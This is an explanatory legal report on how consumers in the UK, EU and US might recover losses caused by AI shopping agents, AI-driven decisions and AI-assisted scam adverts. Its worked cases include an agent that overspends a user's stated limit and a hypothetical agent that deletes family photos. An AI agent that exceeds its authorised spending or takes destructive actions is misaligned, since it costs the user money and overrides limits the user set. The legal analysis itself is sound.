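In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer protection regulator, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) interprets it as making the deployer responsible, not the model's developer.

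The guidance is mostly about agents that businesses use to deal with their customers. It applies less clearly to an agent that shops for a customer, although Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* reports the CMA's view that consumer law applies even if a person delegates the decision to a bot.

CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains how the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 might apply to companies that provide agents. The Act bans misleading commercial practices, and the law firm thinks the Act's definitions are wide enough to cover these companies. A provider could break the rules if its agent invents a product detail or misunderstands an instruction, and this leads the average consumer to make a purchase decision they would not otherwise have made.

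The claim of the man in Leeds, whose agent paid £330 despite a £120 limit, depends largely on whether the agent asked him before buying. If it had written "I've found a refundable ticket for £120, shall I buy it?" and he had said yes, but the ticket wasn't refundable, the false statement would have led directly to his decision. If the agent simply bought the £330 ticket, it told him nothing false and he made no decision at the checkout. CMS notes that the present rules assume a person reviews and places the order, and it is unsure how regulators would treat purchases that nobody reviews.

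A provider that breaches the 2024 Act mainly faces action by regulators. To get money for himself, the man would do better to claim under his contract with the provider. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and the fact that an agent spent nearly three times a clear limit is good evidence that its provider did not. CMS says a blanket exclusion of the provider's liability would be unfair and unenforceable.

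His credit card issuer might share that liability under Section 75. An agent subscription costing £200 a year, paid in one go, should pass the £100 threshold, but one costing £20 a month probably wouldn't.

If a business's chatbot misleads a customer into buying from the business, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 is more useful. An English customer can recover damages unless the business proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, whereas Moffatt had to prove that the airline was careless. The Act applies only between the parties to the contract, so the man in Leeds can't use it against his agent's provider over a ticket he bought from an airline.

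Customers may not need to sue when an AI agent buys the wrong ordinary goods. In Britain, they can usually cancel an online purchase for any reason within 14 days of delivery, so a customer whose agent orders the wrong shoes may lose only the return postage. The right to cancel does not cover plane tickets.

### The American rule on errors with electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines electronic agents as programs that act without a person reviewing each step. This covers both a shop's automated checkout and a modern AI agent. Under the Act, programs can form a contract with each other even if no human knew about it, so the man in case B can't escape the $420 purchase just by saying he never saw it.

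The Act does let an individual cancel the effect of some mistakes, and companies can't remove this right in their terms. He has to meet every condition:

| Condition | The $420 ticket |
|---|---|
| The individual made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent | Doubtful, because his own agent made it |
| That electronic agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error | Probably not met, because airline websites normally show the price and fare before payment |
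| He promptly told the other side about the error and that he didn't mean to be bound | Met if he contacts the airline as soon as he notices |
| He takes reasonable steps to return what he received, and has not benefited from it | Met if he gives up the ticket and does not fly |

The rule suits someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that takes the order without showing a summary. The man could argue that the agent was only his tool, so its error was his. That might satisfy the first condition, but the second would still be a problem because the airline showed his tool a review page. His argument would be stronger if the agent had ordered through a direct software connection with no review step.

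If the error rule doesn't help him, ordinary contract law still applies. American courts can release someone from a contract because of their own mistake if the other side knew or should have known about it. That would help if the agent had sent the airline his $150 limit with the order, but not if the airline saw only a valid card and a passenger's name.

### When a government runs the AI

If a benefits office's AI system wrongly stops a woman's payments, consumer law does little for her because she hasn't bought anything. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states for whether a person in her position could find out that AI had influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected. A model helped code the text and people reviewed the results. The study also included interviews with nine members of North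 Carolina's AI council.

North Carolina officials had binding duties to keep track of the state's AI systems. They were also supposed to notify people the systems might affect, but the framework containing that duty, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right. The AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions were still only recommendations. The state has since assigned responsibility for them and set dates in a July 2026 plan.

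A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out. Its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept appeals and human oversight. The woman could still use the benefits office's ordinary appeal process, but she might never learn that an AI system was involved, and that could be her best argument.

The detailed findings come from one state, and they concern what its documents provide for. Nobody has measured how claimants fared.

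### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective system even if the developer was not careless. Free open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied as part of a business.

The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. The directive makes this easier, because a claimant with enough evidence for a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary. It will presume that the product was defective if:

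- the company does not disclose the evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

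These rules would suit case B very well if the directive covered the loss, because the agent's logs are on the provider's servers and spending $420 against a $150 limit looks like an obvious malfunction. The directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It leaves purely financial losses, such as money spent on a bad purchase, to national law. If the agent had instead deleted his family photos while tidying his laptop, he could claim the cost of restoring them.

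Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, find that product liability under India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 also excludes economic loss. They think a chatbot that gives false information about refunds could still count as a deficient service, but the Act does not cover free services. They knew of no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. It could have applied to any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Its disclosure rule would probably not have covered a shopping agent, because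 shopping was not on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

### Suing the developer without those rules

People who deal with a business's AI often have no contract with the company that built it. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian legal publication National Magazine, discusses whether a developer owes consumers a duty of care in that situation. Courts in Britain and North America are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims between strangers, so they may often find no such duty.

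The woman in case A would have even more trouble suing the maker of the voice-cloning software. She would first have to find out which program the criminal had used. She would then have to persuade a court that its maker owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with and was responsible for a crime that a customer chose to commit.

Developers have also won on fault. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* describes a Georgia case in which ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The judge found that OpenAI had not been negligent. The case concerned defamation, and the journalist who received the false statement never published it, so the ruling offers little guidance on claims by customers who lose money.

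A pending case is closer to that situation. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a woman who paid for ChatGPT says its faulty confidentiality agreements left her intellectual property unprotected. She is suing OpenAI for misrepresentation and breach of contract, and argues that the company should be bound by a contract the chatbot tried to sign. A ruling for her on that argument would go well beyond Moffatt, and the Hangzhou court rejected a similar one.

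Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously, according to DLA Piper. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly to blame. The law does not create a new right to sue, so a Californian in case B would still need a good contract or negligence claim.

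Elsewhere in the US there is little guidance. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as wide open in June, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) still called the legal protections "murky" in October.

### What developers' terms allow

A user who pays the developer directly has a contract with it, but the contract usually limits the developer's liability. In 2025, OpenAI's American terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same formula but counted only six months of payments.

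Under the OpenAI formula, the man in case B could recover at most $100 if he used a free account. If he had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240, still less than the $420 ticket. If he had paid $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, more than the price of the ticket. Customers who pay the least have the least protection, although a free agent can waste as much money as an expensive one.

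Terms like these also tend to warn that the output may be wrong and to exclude indirect losses. American courts enforce such limits more readily than British courts do against consumers. American courts may refuse to enforce them if the company committed fraud, and many also refuse if it was grossly negligent.

### What it costs to sue

Moffatt paid C$125 in fees, which the award reimbursed, and won C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal decided the case on documents alone, 15 months after the first flight. Suing a large company rarely gets easier than this, but many people would still have given up when the airline first refused.

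In England, under the 2025 fee scale, the man in Leeds would pay £50 to start a claim for £330 and £59 for a hearing. He would get the £109 back if he won. He normally couldn't recover the cost of a lawyer, and two hours of a lawyer's time at £200 an hour would cost more than the ticket.

For the American in case B, suppose that a small claims court charges him $30, which he gets back if he wins, and that he loses $200 in pay to attend the hearing. If his chance of winning is p, the claim is worth bringing when:

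420p − 30(1 − p) − 200 > 0

His chance of winning therefore has to be just over 51%, which is high given that no American court has decided a similar case. He also has to account for preparation time and the risk that a cap in the provider's terms will reduce his award. With a $240 cap, his chance of winning would have to be above 85%.

Developers' terms often require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration and bar them from class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many customers. The terms usually still allow claims in small claims court. The ban on class actions matters more than the arbitration requirement, because few lawyers would take a case over a single $420 loss, though one might take a case that combined ten thousand of them.

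Alternative dispute resolution, in which an independent body settles a complaint out of court, is cheaper than suing. Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) notes the start of a new UK regime for it in the spring. But most businesses can refuse to take part, whereas a bank can't refuse when a customer takes a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### When a regulator can win the money

A regulator can bring one case on behalf of thousands of people whose losses are too small to sue over. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and can also order it to compensate customers, without going to court first. A fine does not compensate the victims, so they depend on the CMA also ordering compensation.

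The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has had more trouble getting money for victims since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual court route. It can still win refunds when a company breaks one of its specific rules, or through a longer process if the company acted dishonestly. Many companies also agree to pay as part of a settlement.

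DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A settlement that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC can use such payments for refunds, but $193,000 split among 10,000 subscribers, for example, would give each person $19.30.

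Cases like this are about what a company advertised. If an agent occasionally misreads an instruction, the FTC would struggle to show deception unless the company had promised that the agent wouldn't.

State attorneys general can usually ask a court for penalties, which go to the state, and restitution, which goes to residents. New York's suit over scams on Zelle could lead to restitution.

The man with the $420 ticket could benefit in the same way if his state sued his agent's provider. The state's case would be strongest if the provider had advertised that the agent stayed within users' spending limits while knowing that it often did not.

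## Complaints to online platforms

Many scams reach their victims through an advert or a profile on a social network. Victims usually can't reach the criminal, but they can complain to the platform. A complaint can get the scam taken down, which may protect others, but it very rarely gets any money back. The EU gives users the most ways to complain, while Britain relies mainly on a regulator. American victims have to sue, and a 1996 law largely protects platforms from these lawsuits.

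Suppose a woman in Ghent sees a Facebook advert in which an AI-generated fake of a well-known economist recommends an investment. She pays €5,000 and discovers a week later that the investment company does not exist.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act offers her

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Five of its articles could matter to her.

| Article | What it requires | What she can get |
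|---|---|---|
| 16 (notice) | The platform must accept reports of illegal content and tell her what it decides | Removal of the advert |
| 17 (reasons) | The platform must explain a restriction to the person whose content or account it restricts | Nothing, unless it restricts her own account |
| 20 (internal complaint) | The platform must reconsider its decision for free if she complains within six months, and can't leave this to software alone | Removal, if the platform first refused |
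| 21 (dispute body) | The platform must engage in good faith with an independent body | A non-binding decision that the advert should go |
| 54 (compensation) | The platform is liable for losses caused by its breach of the Act | Up to €5,000, if she wins in court |

She would struggle to win under Article 54. She would have to show that Facebook broke a duty in the Act and that the breach caused her loss. She reported the advert after she had paid, so Facebook's handling of her own report can't have caused her loss. If other people had reported the same advert earlier and Facebook had ignored them, she would have a much better case, but she has no easy way to find out.

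Her report may help someone else. The platform's protection from liability depends on its not knowing about the illegal material, so a report that gives the exact link and explains why the advert is illegal can end that protection. If she reports the advert on Tuesday and a man pays the same fraudsters on Thursday, he can argue that Facebook already knew. Some banks will be able to make the same argument when they reclaim refunds under the EU payments regulation.

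A victim of a scam advert should take screenshots before reporting it. The largest platforms must keep a public archive that shows each advert and who paid for it, but they leave out those details once they have removed an advert for breaking the law or their rules. A successful report can therefore hide the most accessible evidence of who was behind the scam.

In her case, Article 17 requires Facebook to give the scammer an explanation, because the advert it removes is his. She would be entitled to an explanation if a criminal had hijacked her account to promote the scheme and Facebook had suspended the account.

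Internal complaints succeed fairly often overall. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that, according to European Commission figures, users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms reversed about 30% of them. That rate is a poor guide to a fraud victim's chances, since the total covers every kind of content and includes many complaints from people who wanted their own posts restored.

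### What the dispute bodies achieve

If Facebook refuses twice, she can go to a certified dispute body, and the platform pays for the procedure. Article 21 requires these bodies to be independent and to charge users at most a nominal fee, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

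Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It found 12,400 of them eligible and decided over 10,200. In 72% of its decisions the platform never supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. It saw the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

Few of those decisions concerned fraud, a category the centre only began to accept in December 2025. It reviewed 45 suspected scams that platforms had left up and thought 36 (80%) should have been removed, the highest rate for any type of content. It also reviewed 33 posts that platforms had removed as scams and disagreed with 19 of the removals. The numbers are small, but they suggest that platforms miss some scams and wrongly remove other posts as scams. Fraud was the largest category of new eligible disputes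 in March 2026, so the next report should be more informative.

The woman in Ghent would have to argue that the advert broke Facebook's own rules, because the centre doesn't decide whether content is illegal. It also doesn't take complaints about impersonation or hacked accounts, so she couldn't complain to it about a profile that a criminal had set up with her son's name and photos to ask her for money. The centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, by which time most scam adverts have probably done their damage.

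Platforms often ignore the decisions. Three civil society groups, which mostly complained about hate speech, won about two-thirds of the more than 1,000 cases the centre reviewed, but the centre knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had acted on.

Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, give better figures for how often platforms comply with the decisions of User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it completed, although many of these were also default decisions. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's view in almost 90% of cases, against about 13% for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than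 7% of Meta cases. Even if a Facebook user wins, the advert will therefore probably stay up.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

British law treats the fake video differently depending on whether someone paid to promote it. If an ordinary account posts it, the Online Safety Act 2023 already applies. Platforms must prevent users from encountering fraudulent posts and swiftly remove any that appear, according to a ministerial answer from April in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). If the video runs as a paid advert, separate duties cover the largest social networks and search engines, but those duties are not yet in force.

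The communications regulator, Ofcom, published its plans for tackling fraud in paid adverts on 10 July 2026. Ofcom (2026) lists nearly 40 measures, such as checking that advertisers work for the business they claim to represent, banning accounts that post scams, and letting only authorised firms advertise financial services. Platforms would also have to test their AI advert-making tools for ways criminals could misuse them. No major platform had all the measures in place when Ofcom wrote the plans. In its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), Ofcom promises final decisions by mid-2027 at the latest, after which Parliament has to approve the codes.

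Once the duties apply, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. Victims get none of that money. Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints, and the Act has no equivalent of the EU's dispute bodies or right to compensation. A British victim who paid by bank transfer should claim from her bank, and report the advert mainly to protect other people.

### Section 230 in American courts

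Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally bars claims that treat a platform as the publisher of something another person provided. A scammer writes the advert, so the platform that displays it usually has a strong defence. Victims have recently tried to get around this defence by arguing that the platform helped to write the advert or that it broke a promise to its users.

In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two suits over adverts for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. The scammers drew people into chat groups, talked them into buying the shares, and sold their own at the inflated price. Some of the adverts appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, an investor from the television programme *Shark Tank*.

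In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to make the adverts. The law professor Tushnet (2026) reports in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that a Reuters journalist asked one of these tools for an advert about making 10% a week. The tool added lines of its own, including an offer of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its software had generated the false statements.

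In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, two financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had stolen argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the adverts. Seeborg dismissed the suit because the scammers had written the content and Meta had only helped to spread it.

The investors in *Bouck* lost their early advantage in June, when Judge Seeborg dismissed their case. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that a federal securities statute bars most state-law class actions that blame false statements for a purchase of listed shares. The investors had brought their case under that bar by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the losses in those two at nearly $30m.

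The securities statute would not bar a claim by someone who lost money to a fake shop, or to an investment company that never existed, because neither involves listed shares. An American in the same position as the woman in Ghent could therefore still use the *Bouck* argument if Meta's tools had produced part of the advert. She would need Meta's records to prove that they had, and rulings by one trial judge do not bind others. Seeborg thought the adverts so ridiculous that Meta must have known they were fraudulent, but Tushnet points out that the more obvious a fraud is, the harder it is for a victim to show that believing it was reasonable.

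When the advisers in *Suddeth* tried again, they dropped their claims about the adverts and admitted that the impersonation had happened only in encrypted WhatsApp groups, a concession Meta calls "fatal" to their case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At a hearing in August, the judge found Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

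### Whether Facebook promised to act

Claims that a platform broke its own promises have lasted longer in court. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*, and sued Meta in 2021. Another user in the case lost a car in a fake swap. Facebook's terms said that if it learned of harmful conduct, "we will take appropriate action". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 does not cover a platform's duty to keep its own promise.

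In September 2025 the trial judge, Jeffrey White, let the contract claims proceed. He also refused to apply the limit on damages in Facebook's terms, calling it unconscionable because it was too low to make suing worthwhile. Users of AI agents could make the same argument, since developers' terms contain similar caps. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, thinks the ruling could make Facebook liable for all the scams that any self-service advertising system inevitably lets through.

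Consumer groups answer in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) that they want Meta held only to promises it chose to make. Their reading is narrower than the one Goldman fears, because the duty starts only when Meta learns of a scam. It is less clear when a company "learns" of something only its software has examined. Seeborg was unsympathetic to Meta on this point in *Bouck*, but he also read similar terms as binding users and not Meta, so two judges in the same district now disagree.

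The Ninth Circuit is considering Meta's appeal. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argues it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Even if Meta loses, the case goes back to the trial court, so any payment is still a long way off.

In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued Meta in Washington, D.C., under the city's consumer protection law, seeking damages for local Facebook users. Meta has asked the court to dismiss the suit. In its reply, Meta said its terms "make no guarantees" that its products will always be safe (quoted in Winters, 2026).

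### How much fraud comes through platforms

About two-thirds of British APP scams begin on technology platforms, according to UK Finance data in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026). This is a share of the number of scams rather than the money lost, and many of them are small purchase scams. UK Finance also has an interest in the figure, since its members pay the refunds and it wants technology firms to face stronger obligations.

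Reuters reported, in an article carried by AML Intelligence, that a British regulator found Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. I expect the figure is a share of cases rather than losses, because online purchase scams are numerous and involve small sums.

In July the Payment Systems Regulator promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims. These figures may settle the matter, but the regulator does not seem to have published them by early December.

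Internal documents that Reuters obtained show that Meta projected 2024 earnings of $16bn from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*. TheWrap's *Meta Rakes in Over $16 Billion on Fraudulent Ads* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view" and that the true share of revenue was far below 10%. The $16bn was an internal projection that included banned goods as well as scams, so it does not measure Meta's actual income from fraud.

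The Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham also report from the documents that Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges likely scammers below that level more for their adverts. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep advertising. Stone told Reuters that the higher prices make suspects less competitive in advert auctions. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* adds that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The policy may therefore reduce scams, but Meta still earns money from advertisers it suspects.

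Ofcom explains, without relying on leaked documents, that victims bear most of the cost of scam adverts and that platforms lose revenue by removing them. A shop that cheats its customers faces chargebacks, but the platform that sold it the advert faces them only if the shop disputes the advertising bill.

### Complaining to an AI company

The man in case B, whose agent bought the $420 ticket, can take fewer formal steps than the woman in Ghent. The Digital Services Act's rules on internal complaints and dispute bodies cover platforms that spread users' content to the public. A private shopping agent doesn't do that, so the man depends on whatever the agent's provider offers.

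AI companies usually put a rating button beside each answer. Users can press it to report a problem, but this doesn't open a claim, and they shouldn't expect a reply. Forms for reporting harmful content are similar. To ask for money, users have to contact customer support, where a chatbot often answers first. Support staff can refund a subscription fairly easily, but a $20 refund covers little of the price of a $420 ticket.

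A formal dispute notice is more useful. OpenAI's American terms in 2025 required customers to describe a dispute in a web form and allow 60 days for informal settlement before starting arbitration. He should state the sum he wants, attach his instructions and the booking confirmation, and ask the company to preserve the agent's log. He should contact the airline and his card issuer without waiting for an answer, because their deadlines keep running.

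The man in Leeds can also use data protection law to request a copy of his personal data, which should include his messages to the agent and its replies. British and EU companies normally have a month to answer. The company may withhold some technical records, but the copy could be enough to prove the £120 limit to a card issuer or a small claims court. No AI company seems to publish how many users complain about purchases by agents, or how many get their money back.

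## Reporting an incident and what the report does for the victim

Reporting a harm to an authority is separate from claiming money, and most reports bring the victim none. Reporting a fraudulent transfer quickly can help the victim recover money, because a bank may be able to freeze it before the criminal moves it on. Reports of serious AI failures mostly help to warn other people and show authorities where problems are building up.

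### How the FBI gets money frozen

The woman in Chicago who sent $4,000 to a scammer using a clone of her son's voice has no federal right to a refund, so she should call her bank immediately and ask it to recall the transfer. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* also tells victims to request a hold harmless letter, in which the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if returning the money was a mistake.

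She should then file a complaint with IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, giving the account numbers, banks, date and amount. If the complaint meets IC3's criteria, its Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. According to the FBI, the team handled 3,900 such cases in 2025, in which criminals had tried to take $1.164bn, and $679m (58%) was frozen. The share frozen was 61% for transfers within the US and, by subtraction, about 52% for transfers abroad.

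Most people who complain to IC3 can't expect anything like 58%. The 3,900 cases were about 0.4% of the year's complaints, and the frozen money was about 3% of all reported losses. The average case involved almost $300,000. In the past, most cases came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The team acted on 642 of the more than 200,000 complaints that people aged 60 and over filed in 2025, and about half of the $65m at stake was frozen.

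The woman in Chicago may have lost too little to qualify. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* mentions "established thresholds" for transfers abroad but doesn't give them. *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, the American title insurance industry's trade body, listed a $50,000 minimum and a 72-hour limit. But the FBI asks people to report fraud whatever the amount.

A report can also save the next victim's money. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri sent over $1.3m to a fake title company, and the team had the receiving account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6m to the same account. The receiving bank, already on alert, queried the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

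### Where the money goes in the first hour

Criminals rarely leave stolen money in the account that first receives it. They send it on to what Frontier Economics (2026) calls second-generation mules, whose accounts receive money from another mule rather than directly from the victim. The table shows an invented but plausible route for the £4,000 in case A, assuming the woman in Manchester paid at 8pm.

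| Time | Where the money is | What banks could still freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00pm | £4,000 in the first mule's account | £4,000 |
| 8:10pm | £2,500 in a second account, £1,500 in a third | £4,000, if both banks get the alert |
| 8:30pm | £2,500 at a crypto exchange, £1,500 in the third account | £1,500, or £4,000 if the exchange helps |
| 9:00pm | £2,500 in a private crypto wallet, £500 in cash, £1,000 in the third account | £1,000 |
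| Next morning | All in crypto or cash | Nothing |

Her son rings at nine, so calling the bank straight afterwards might save £1,000. Each extra account the money passes through also slows the banks down, because the first bank has to work out where the money went before anyone can alert the next. If the FBI's team learns about these "second hop" payments when it starts a request, it will ask the further banks for freezes too. Thieves who take over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to different banks.

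FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says it has the best chance of stopping or recovering a fraudulent wire transfer if the victim reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. The 72-hour window is a guide for international wires, and a victim who used an instant payment system shouldn't wait even overnight to report the fraud.

How much a freeze matters to the victim depends on her other rights. The woman in Manchester should get at least £3,900 from her bank anyway, so any money frozen mostly saves the two banks from paying. For the woman in Chicago, frozen money may be all she gets back.

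### Frozen money is not yet returned

Since 2015, FinCEN's programme with foreign authorities has stopped $1.8bn sent abroad and recovered just over $1bn of it for 5,790 victims. If banks froze 52% of a victim's money and she recovered the same share of the frozen money as FinCEN's victims did, she would get back roughly 30 cents of each dollar she sent. This is a rough estimate, since some of the frozen money may still be on its way back.

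Several things can delay the return of the money. The receiving bank may want the sending bank to promise to cover any losses, a foreign authority may have its own procedure, and other victims may have a claim on the same account. In the Missouri case, the account held wires from several people, and its owner turned out to be the victim of another scam. ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) reports that the FBI returned $336m to scam victims in 2025, about half the amount its team got frozen that year, though the two sums may not come from the same cases.

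Victims who are waiting for money are also targets for a second fraud. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower, Simon, who lost $800,000 to a fake girlfriend. He tried to report it to the police and the FBI, without result. Then another scammer offered to put him in touch with the Secret Service for a fee. The FBI warns that IC3 never contacts victims directly to ask for information or money.

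### What British police do with a report

In Britain the victim's bank, not the police, tries to stop the payment. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report to the police through Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, and those in Scotland call Police Scotland on 101. Report Fraud tells victims to contact their bank immediately, using a number they trust or by calling 159. *What happens after you report fraud?*, a page from the government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, explains that police analysts look for leads in the reports and pass some to local forces, while the bank handles refund requests.

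Few reports lead to an investigation. In the last full year before the new service, police forces received 50,715 cases, 4% of recorded fraud offences, according to Cavaglieri's *Report Fraud*. A charge or summons followed in 5,530 cases, fewer than one recorded offence in 200. A victim whose case goes no further can rarely challenge the decision. Report Fraud's *FAQs* explain that the police scheme for reviewing decisions normally applies only where officers have identified and interviewed a suspect, and that a complaint about the service can't overturn a decision.

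The City of London Police, which run the service, say the average time to assess a report and update the victim fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. More than 180,000 victims received an outcome in that period. For many, the outcome was an explanation of why the police had closed the case.

The reports are more useful as intelligence. Victims identified AI as a factor in 193 reports in 2024/25 and 956 in 2025/26. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2m to £9.6m, or about £10,000 per report in the second year. Most of the AI reports concerned investment fraud, often with a faked video of a public figure. Some victims believed that criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks, which a bank would want to know. Like the FBI's AI label, the count leaves out victims who didn't realise AI was involved.

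Many victims don't report fraud. In a 2024 Which? survey of fraud victims, 63% had told their bank but only 19% had told Action Fraud. In the US, R Street Institute's *Fraud and Scams* (2026) reports that 13% to 14% of victims tell federal agencies, and that three in four of those who didn't report assumed that doing so wouldn't get their money back. That assumption is fairly accurate in general but wrong in the first few hours, when a report has the best chance of recovering the money.

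### When a refund depends on a police report

Agreeing to a police report is one of the four things a British bank may expect of a customer who claims a scam refund. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, the bank may ask her to make the report herself or to let the bank make it. Take Five's *Reimbursement*, a guide for victims, asks for consent "where possible and reasonable". Cavaglieri says banks may need a crime reference number to process the claim, so it is worth getting one on the first day.

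Under the EU payments regulation, victims of bank impersonation will have to file a police report to get a refund. American banks can't require one before investigating an unauthorised transfer.

The man in case B has nothing to report to the police, because nobody stole from him.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes companies report some AI failures, but the reports go to authorities. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. The provider, which is usually the developer, must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes any of these:

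- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, ten if someone died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It then has to investigate and correct the problem. If a business using the system can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the business has to report instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The authority must act within seven days and tell the European Commission. If fundamental rights are involved, it must also inform the bodies that enforce them.

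Nobody has to tell the person who was harmed that a report exists. A woman whose benefits stopped because of a faulty system might never learn of a report about her case, and the report would give her no claim to money.

The reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems will probably apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to those dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and the duty can hardly apply before the rules do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026. The amendments also send some reports directly to the Commission's AI Office when that office alone supervises the provider, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

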